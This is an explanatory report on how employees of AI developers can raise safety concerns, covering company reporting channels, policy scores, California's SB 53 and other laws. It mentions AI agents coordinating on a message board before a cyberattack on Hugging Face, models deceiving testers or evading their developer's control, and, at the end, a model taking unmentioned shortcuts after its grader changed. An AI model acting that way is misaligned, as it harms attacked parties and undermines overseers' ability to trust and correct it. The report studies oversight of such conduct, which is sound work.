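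The third explanation is that infrastructure engineers stay silent, which is plausible because they could lose equity, visas and future jobs by speaking up. However, engineers do seem willing to express some concerns. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". That is probably several times the size of the company's safety teams, which means many signatories must have had other jobs. Engineers seem more likely to avoid revealing specific facts on their own than to avoid the subject of safety.

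The absence of public cases is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations, because two very different companies could both have none. As an invented example, suppose 100 engineers at each company notice a serious problem. At the first, which mostly listens, 60 report it and 15 of them get no adequate response. At the second, where people mostly stay silent, ten report it and five get no adequate response. If each engineer who gets no adequate response has a one in 20 chance of going public by name, the chance of seeing no public case is 46% at the first company and 77% at the second.

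A staff survey like the Australian public-sector one could distinguish the two companies if it also covered what happened after each report. The jobs of the two people who emailed OpenAI's executives may be the most informative missing detail. If the two were reinforcement learning or infrastructure engineers, members of the groups missing from the table had given a specific warning before the most serious incident of the year, and the problem was that executives overruled them.

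## Reporting channels inside the companies

The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring emailed executives directly, and the executives overruled them. Employees can also use formal channels, which OpenAI has described publicly in more detail than any other leading developer. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, the company formally investigates misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of its safety rules. It reviews AI safety concerns, such as an unsafe model or a gap in testing, less formally.

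| Channel at OpenAI | What happens to a report | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager or open discussion | Colleagues discuss it, and managers are supposed to escalate it promptly if necessary | Usually whoever runs the project |
| Compliance, legal, HR or security, for misconduct | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | The appropriate manager, after hearing the findings |
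| Compliance, for safety concerns | Compliance staff review it with technical experts | Compliance staff, who close the matter or escalate it |
| Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline | Compliance staff read it and can question the sender without learning who it is | The same people as for a named report |
| Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee | They receive the safety concerns that Compliance escalates | Leadership, overseen by the board committee |

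OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, because judging a concern takes a lot of context. An evaluator who speaks up at a launch meeting reaches people who understand the model and may be able to postpone the launch immediately. But her concern may go unrecorded, and the person who answers her may be the one whose plan she is criticising.

If an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two working days and to update the employee within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, staff may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. OpenAI sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and only promises to tell the employee when the review is over.

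An employee may not know whether she is reporting misconduct or a safety concern. Suppose a team launches a model without a test that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. Skipping the test on purpose is misconduct, which OpenAI should investigate, while forgetting it is a safety concern, which gets the informal review. Someone who notices the missing test will rarely know which happened, so any evidence that the team acted deliberately is worth including in the report.

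In the informal review, compliance staff check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether they decided correctly. The executives who received the two employees' emails knew about the problem and had the authority to decide. Compliance could therefore have closed the matter as a properly made business decision, or taken it to the board committee, which might have changed the outcome. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that employees who disagree with a result have no stated right of appeal and no direct route to that committee. OpenAI said in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that board members accept reports, but the policy's list of contacts doesn't include any.

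### How the other companies compare

The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come mostly from what the companies told the Future of Life Institute. xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey, so its answers are from the winter 2025 survey.

| Company | Published rules | Contractors and former staff | Anonymous reports | Breaches of its own safety framework | A recipient outside management | Outcomes published |
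|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Contractors yes, former staff only where EU law requires it | Yes | Covered | Board committees, if staff escalate the report | No |
| Anthropic | Policy on framework breaches only | Both | Yes | Covered | None named in the December 2025 version | No |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Both, with fewer channels | Yes | Covered | Board members | No |
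| Meta | Code of conduct | Both | Yes | New procedure in preparation in mid-2026 | None named for AI reports | No |
| xAI | None | Unclear | Yes, with no technical protection specified | Not listed | None named, apart from government agencies | No |

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. A separate, unpublished policy covers other wrongdoing. Employees can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. The report goes to a member of management, either the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time) or, if it concerns that officer, Anthropic's president.

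Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had since added more channels, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An engineer who isn't sure whether a skipped test matters could use this to find out without accusing anyone. But the institute still gave Anthropic zero out of ten for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

Google DeepMind's staff rely on Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. In its survey answers, the company said these cover pressure to lower safety standards and misleading statements to regulators or outside evaluators. OpenAI did not select misleading statements when it answered the same question. Its employees can still report some such statements as violations of law, because SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

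Meta was preparing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. All reports would ultimately go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. These people should be able to understand a technical complaint and act on it. However, if a researcher complained that the Chief AI Officer was rushing a launch, the complaint would go to that same officer.

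xAI listed only breaches of law as concerns to report, and the internal recipients were managers, HR and the legal department. An engineer who found that Grok had deceived its testers would therefore have had no clear basis for a report unless the deception also broke the law.

The institute cites Microsoft, which it does not rate, as one of the large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Microsoft is ahead of the five developers in the table on this point. But it is so large that reports about AI safety may be too few to be noticeable in the totals.

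### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 sets a minimum standard for "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. More companies have probably met them since. The required channel works as follows:

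1. An employee whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents submits a report, anonymously if she wishes. She must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.
2. The company updates her every month on its investigation and on anything it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company informs its officers and directors of the reports it has received and how it has responded.

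A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model's tendency to flatter users would not qualify. Employees can also report a developer for ignoring its own published safety framework, because that violates SB 53, and they don't need to estimate how many people it might kill or injure.

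An employee who sees results in the monthly updates has a reason to report again, and one who sees only excuses learns sooner that she should take her concern elsewhere.

Quarterly reports to directors are useful for problems that develop slowly. In the summer of 2026, 14 days passed between the alert that led OpenAI's on-call staff to the agents' message board and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had filed a report on the day of that alert, directors who were briefed only once a quarter would have had about a 15% chance (14 days out of 91) of hearing about it before the attack began. A warning filed three months before the attack would almost certainly have reached them in time. A company can tell its board sooner, and would need to if the danger were urgent.

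An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but LawAI points out that SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief. For example, an evaluator might misread a log that most of her colleagues would have understood, and sincerely believe that a model is trying to escape its developer's control. She could use the channel, but if the company worked out who she was and demoted her, she might have no claim under SB 53.

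OpenAI's written policy leaves out some of these duties. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights or a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know to expect it. The policy does open the anonymous hotline to everyone who works for the company, not just the employees SB 53 requires it to include.

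### What the Future of Life Institute's scores measure

The institute scores whistleblowing policies from zero to ten on each of 29 items, which are divided into five equally weighted groups. The table shows its results for the five developers.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
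| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average, summer 2026 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Average, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The French developer Mistral and China's Alibaba each scored 0.5, and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored zero. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave 8.35 to ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems.

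The gap between xAI and the other four companies is large enough to be meaningful, but the order of the top three isn't meaningful. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy clearly provides for it. Changing that score to ten would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports and updating reporters promptly, but the policy's deadlines for doing so apply only to reports of misconduct. Changing both of those scores to zero, as is arguably right for safety concerns, would lower the average by 0.8.

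Meta's large improvement may also be partly due to the scoring method. The institute gives zero when it has no information, and Meta answered the summer survey but not the winter one. Its score for rules specific to AI safety rose from zero to eight even though it was still writing some of those rules. The institute adds that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director undermines its reasonable scores on paper.

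Four of the five companies scored zero for checking whether their systems work, and Meta scored two. None showed that it measures how satisfied reporters are or how often they suffer retaliation, and none has an outside auditor certify its system. Only Meta scored any points for training staff and investigators.

### What staff know about the channels

AIWI's *AI Companies* reports, based on interviews with current and former employees and contractors, that many insiders don't know about or don't understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing.

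AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or what share gave each answer. People who distrust their employer are also more likely to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers, so the interviews are good evidence that some staff distrust the channels, but not that most do.

AIWI developed a larger survey with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and xAI. The questions cover what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from doing so, how their company evaluates concerns and where employees could take them. AIWI has promised a report, but had apparently not published any results by early December 2026. Respondents need not name their employer and AIWI will not rank companies, so the report probably won't show which company's staff trust its reporting channels most. A developer could survey its own staff to find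 out how much they trust its channels. The Future of Life Institute suggests a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

When AIWI campaigned for developers to publish their policies, one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, Transformer reports. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Evidence from other industries

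In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to AIWI, companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts.

As with the hospital's incident reports, the number of reports depends on employees' willingness to report as well as on how many problems occur. Suppose one company has 200 problems a year and employees report 10% of them, while another has 100 problems and employees report half. The first company gets 20 reports and the second gets 50, but managers remain unaware of 180 problems at the first company and only 50 at the second. Unreported problems are more likely to grow until a regulator or a plaintiff finds them.

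The study does not prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. Well-run companies may have trusted hotlines and also break fewer laws, without one causing the other. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a large number of hotline reports is a bad sign. The researchers could also measure trouble through fines and lawsuits, which didn't depend on employees' willingness to report. No equivalent measure exists for a model that a developer uses only internally, so a lack of hotline reports about it would be hard to interpret.

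EQS, a firm that sells reporting systems, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the losses. These are the companies' own estimates, and they can't include losses nobody has discovered.

A channel can also fail for simple reasons. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them, and found that about a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an incorrect email address. The Future of Life Institute's scores could not reveal such faults because they are based on documents and companies' own answers. An AI developer could check for them by sending its hotline a few realistic trial reports each year, some of them technical, and tracking who reads them and how long it takes to get a useful answer.

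### Whether a company's lawyers can be trusted with a report

The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. AIWI quotes its reasoning that company lawyers must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower" and need not pass a complaint on to the government. OpenAI has largely moved the handling of reports to a compliance team, but this only partly addresses the concern, because AIWI could not tell how independent that team is of the legal department and executives. OpenAI also does not rule out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence from an employee who later sues over retaliation.

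AIWI also says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. Whether this makes internal reporting dangerous depends on what share of all reporters report internally. If 95% do, roughly as in the survey of federal employees, the figure is no evidence of extra risk. If 75% do, as among the successful SEC whistleblowers AIWI mentions, internal reporters are about six times as likely as others to suffer retaliation. Some extra risk is likely, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential tip it doesn't know about.

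The companies have a reasonable case for hearing concerns first. Their own staff understand the systems and can stop a training run within minutes, while an outside agency might need weeks to work out what a log means. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) says its technology has implications for national security, so its confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Most whistleblowers seem willing to try the company first. The journalist James Ball writes in Transformer that whistleblowers who come to him have usually raised their concerns informally more than once, and almost all have then tried an official channel.

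This argument is most convincing when managers don't know about the problem. Telling the leaders of OpenAI's incident response about the agents' message board in early July 2026 would have served both the company and the public, and it would hardly have mattered whether the message came through a lawyer. The argument is much weaker when executives have already heard the warning and rejected it, because the company's lawyers may then see it as their job to defend that decision. AIWI therefore suggests that insiders consider how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the issue. It also recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

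OpenAI could keep safety concerns inside the company without making management their only reader, by sending every concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee at the same time as to Compliance. The committee would have to read many minor complaints, and its members may also want a profitable launch. But the people whose decision an employee is questioning, and their staff, could no longer keep her report from the board.

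## Legal protection and channels outside the company, by type of worker

An employee who gets no useful answer inside the company can take her warning to a government body. Whether the law then protects her from dismissal depends on her job, where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. California law matters most because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

### California's two tiers

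Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a law and report it to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, widened what this protection covers by placing new legal duties on AI developers. Besides the rules on safety frameworks and false statements described earlier, it requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. LawAI notes that employees have legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's claims about its framework, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

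Many dangers break no law, and SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Besides the threshold given earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident), the risk must involve a model doing one of three things:

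- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The single-incident rule could exclude very large harms. If an AI agent stole $10 million from each of 200 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents. LawAI adds that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large it is.

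The text of SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it hurts anyone, although SF Public Press, in a comparison with other industries, lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines whose job qualifies for protection.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls the threshold arbitrary and too hard to prove. Industry groups complained that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for companies to know when it applied. The attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty. As a cyberattack by AI agents, it was the type of event that qualifies, but nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion. An employee who saw the agents' message board in May would have had to argue that such agents could do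 far more damage than they later did.

### Four workers under California law

A safety researcher who tests whether a model can escape its developer's control is almost certainly a covered employee. A colleague on the same team who studies only how models flatter users might not be, because flattery is unlikely to lead to a critical safety incident.

A security engineer who guards model weights probably qualifies too, because her job is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights, which is a critical safety incident if it results in property loss. (Under SB 53's separate rules on which incidents companies must report, such access counts only if it causes death or injury.) If she qualifies, she can report any catastrophic risk, including one unrelated to security. But LawAI warns that a court could limit the definition to safety teams, or even to the team members who work on catastrophic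 risks.

An engineer has to judge whether the law would protect her before she reports a concern. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would consider her a covered employee and a 60% chance that it would find her concern serious enough, her estimated chance of protection is only about 42%, assuming the two are independent.

A product manager probably isn't a covered employee, so SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she reported a danger that breaks no law. If she discovers that the company skipped a test its framework requires, she can report that as a breach of law. If she has both concerns, she is therefore safer reporting the breach.

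Even senior employees are legally protected only when they report concerns about certain subjects. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a product would rarely involve any of the three kinds of model behaviour on SB 53's list. To be protected in California, she would probably need to show that she had reported a suspected breach of law.

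A contractor has neither tier of protection, because both cover only employees. He might persuade a court that he was an employee, since California presumes that a worker is one unless the company proves otherwise. That argument is strongest for someone who works full time for one developer over a long period. If he isn't legally an employee, he can still report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public, but SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from ending his contract.

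### How the definition narrowed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. SF Public Press found that legislators replaced this language between 2 and 5 September 2025. On 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that third parties such as red-teamers and auditors had lost their protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, later told SF Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved.

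Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that developers feared losing trade secrets. LawAI argues more convincingly that the people responsible for these risks are best placed to judge them and will make better-informed reports. Industry groups opposed any special rule for AI, arguing that existing law drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct, whereas researchers often disagree about which experiments are dangerous.

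The trade-secret argument against protecting more workers is weak, because SB 53 protects reports only to government officials and certain people inside the company. Covering more workers would not have protected disclosures to the press. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government.

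Some employees' lack of expertise is a better reason for caution, but the reasonable-cause requirement already excludes most uninformed reports, and a product manager who had seen a clear warning from the evaluation team might meet it. Covering everyone would produce some additional unfounded reports. One a year for every 1,000 staff would mean five a year at a company with 5,000 employees, which seems a small burden. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, had backed the early draft and was concerned by the narrower one.

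An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could also file a report first to make dismissal harder. Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But any employee can do the same by reporting a supposed breach of law, so limiting the second tier does little to prevent it.

### Which developers are large enough

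SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to every company that has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its safety framework duties apply only to large developers, those that also have more than $500 million in revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI as large, and it could identify just one other frontier developer, xAI, from public information.

That count is almost certainly too low now. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and the leading developers have clusters at least that powerful. The computing total also includes later reinforcement learning, and the revenue test includes affiliated companies. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that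 it expected to be covered by the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI therefore probably all qualify as large, but companies rarely publish the computing figures needed to confirm this.

### Warnings that are part of the job

A safety evaluator who warns her manager about a dangerous model may face the objection that the warning isn't legally protected because giving it was part of her job. The best-known version of this argument comes from *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which a Los Angeles prosecutor said his office had punished him for a memo questioning a search warrant. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because he wrote it as part of his official duties.

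The First Amendment doesn't restrict private employers, so *Garcetti* itself doesn't apply to an AI company. But some courts have used similar reasoning under employment statutes. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled against a personnel director who lost her job soon after warning her company about possible overtime violations. The court reasoned that monitoring such matters was part of her job, so she had not gone beyond her role to assert anyone's rights against the company.

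The reasoning has some logic, because an employer that pays someone to find faults expects to hear about them, so an ordinary report is weak evidence of conflict. The company might also struggle to dismiss an incompetent evaluator if every routine report gave its author special protection. But if routine reports are unprotected, the people with the best evidence would have the least protection. An evaluator might have to go over her manager's head, or outside the company, before the law protected her.

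Since 2014, California's Section 1102.5 has protected employees who report lawbreaking, whether or not reporting is part of their job. New York's whistleblower law has a similar rule. Congress extended similar protection to federal employees in 2012, although those whose main job is investigating wrongdoing may have to meet a higher standard of proof. The Labor Department's review board has also rejected the argument that reports made as part of an employee's job are unprotected, in cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies.

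SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk does not explicitly cover reports that employees make as part of their jobs. A developer could argue that these reports are unprotected, but it would probably lose. The law defines covered employees by their responsibility for these risks, so excluding reports made as part of that work would leave almost nothing to protect. The California Legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally.

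Even where the law protects reports made as part of the job, retaliation for them is harder to prove. If an engineer makes one report in five years and loses her job three weeks later, the timing is suspicious. An evaluator who reports a problem every week will have made a report within a week of her dismissal whatever the reason for it, so the timing is weak evidence. She would need other evidence, such as a manager's angry reply to a particular report.

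Legal protection can depend more on who receives a report than on whether making it was part of the employee's job. Tomek Korbak, for example, said OpenAI fired him over how he did his job of communicating with METR. SB 53 would not protect what he told METR, even about a catastrophic risk, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. The law could protect warnings he gave his managers.

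### New York, the SEC, Europe and Britain

New York's general whistleblower law doesn't require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers current and former employees, as well as individual contractors. Before going to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. SF Public Press reports that the state relied on this law when it adopted its own AI safety act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The law can therefore protect a product manager in New York who reports a danger that breaks no law, while a product manager in San Francisco probably wouldn't be protected.

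The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepts tips from anyone about violations of securities law. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the Dodd-Frank Act may protect an AI employee for reporting, for example, that a listed company broke securities law when marketing its technology or raising money from investors. Telling investors that a model passed a safety test it had failed could violate securities law, but releasing a dangerous model after describing it honestly would not.

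Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only after she has reported to the SEC, so one who has told only her manager is not protected. A whistleblower whose tip leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of them. Compliance and internal audit staff usually can't claim an award unless they have reported internally and then waited 120 days. A safety evaluator may not count as compliance staff, but she would be wise to ask a lawyer.

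The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, former staff and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects some disclosures to the press, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The Directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach.

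An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but legal protection for doing so comes from the national laws of EU countries. Unlike a colleague in Dublin or Paris, she probably could not rely on those laws if her American employer dismissed her.

British law matters most to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing, in the public interest, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to the health or safety of even one person. The Act covers agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. Workers can report to their employer, to a regulator on an official list or to a member of parliament. They can go to the press only under stricter conditions.

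### Bills before Congress

No federal law specifically protects people who report AI dangers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* page still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. Sayidali and colleagues report that supporters offered nearly identical protections that month as an amendment to the annual defence bill. S.1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

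The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, to their managers, a regulator or any member of Congress. Workers who suffered retaliation could win their jobs back with double back pay, and a contract could not force them into private arbitration. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if it had not decided within 180 days.

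Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out several gaps. The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could let a developer argue that even a superficial response was appropriate, leaving the whistleblower unprotected. The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, so it would not protect a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 unless she had also reported a breach of federal law or a mishandled danger.

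Staff of outside evaluators would have no protection against the developer either. METR's researchers, for example, do not work for the companies whose models they test. A developer could respond to an unwelcome disclosure by ending METR's access, and the researcher would have no claim against it. More people may soon be in this position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

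Whistleblower protection is less prominent in the newer bills. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Section 113 of that draft would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Hashim and colleagues compare Representative Lori Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, but mention no whistleblower terms in any of them. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also mentions none. Summaries often leave out such clauses, so this is only weak evidence that the bills contain none. None of the three would override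 stronger state laws, so California's and New York's protections would remain in force.

### What the recipients can do with a report

| Recipient | Can it investigate? | What can it compel? |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes, with subpoenas, if a breach of law is suspected | Can sue for up to $1 million per breach of SB 53, but has no clear mandate over lawful dangers |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Reviews developers' incident reports and may review the public's | No clear power to make a company change its behaviour |
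| SEC | Yes, with subpoenas, for securities violations | Penalties and court orders, but only under securities law |
| Congress | Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses | Cannot fine a developer or stop a launch without a new law |
| New York Attorney General | Yes, with subpoenas, for breaches of state law | Can ask a court for penalties and orders |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on a model's sale |
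| Listed UK regulators | Yes, each within its own field | Depends on the regulator |
| UK AI Security Institute | Can test models that developers share with it | Nothing |
| Journalists and outside evaluators | Only with information that people agree to share | Nothing |

In California, a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may be protected but find no one who can act on her report. SB 53 lets her go to the state's Attorney General or "a federal authority", but LawAI found in January 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over such risks. That may be changing in practice. Hashim and colleagues describe the Trump administration as already, in effect, approving models before release, so a federal official might be able to delay a launch without any new law. LawAI and Luskin both doubt whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so a California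 employee who wants protection has reason to be cautious about contacting one first.

California's Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline. Staff refer calls to the appropriate agency and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees. The summary will be the first official evidence of how much these employees use this route, but it won't show how many product managers or contractors had concerns and didn't report them.

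A retaliation claim in California can cost a developer more than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large. The employee can sue, recover legal fees and ask a court to block her dismissal while the case continues. A court order blocking the dismissal stays in force during an appeal, which could be especially valuable to someone whose visa depends on her job.

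Federal trade-secret law gives every type of worker, including contractors, immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it does not prevent dismissal.

The table shows who could expect protection from retaliation by the developer. Each state, EU or UK column applies to people who work in that jurisdiction and report to a recipient that its law recognises.

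| Worker | California: breach of law | California: lawful catastrophic risk | New York: breach or serious danger | Dodd-Frank: securities violation | EU: breach of the AI Act | UK: breach or danger | S.1792, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes, if responsible for such risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
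| Product manager | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual contractor | No, unless a court finds he is an employee | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Outside evaluator's staff | No | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful | No |

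## Which channels would reach the people who see each kind of failure

The four people in this section are fictional. They all work in San Francisco for a large AI developer whose internal channels resemble OpenAI's. Each has already seen the evidence, so exposure (e) is 1, and the chance of an effective report depends on recognition (r), speaking (s) and connection (c). The numbers are guesses, meant to show where each report is most likely to fail.

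| Person | r | s | c | Chance of an effective report | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning engineer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8% | Recognition |
| Contract red-teamer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4% | Speaking |
| Security engineer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8% | Connection |
| Policy writer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% | Speaking |

The weakest step has the most room to improve. The reinforcement learning engineer's overall chance would rise fivefold if she were certain to recognise the problem, but by less than half if she were certain to speak up.

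### The engineer who sees hidden shortcuts

After her team changes the program that grades a model's work, the engineer reads 50 of the model's attempts from before the change and 50 from after. The model took a shortcut without mentioning it in 5 of the earlier attempts and 11 of the later ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Her team lead points this out, and the run continues.

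Recognition is the weak step because neither of them knows whether anything is wrong. If she had a model search 500 attempts from each period and found the same proportions, she could practically rule out chance. She would still have to show that the shortcuts were cheating rather than efficient solutions.

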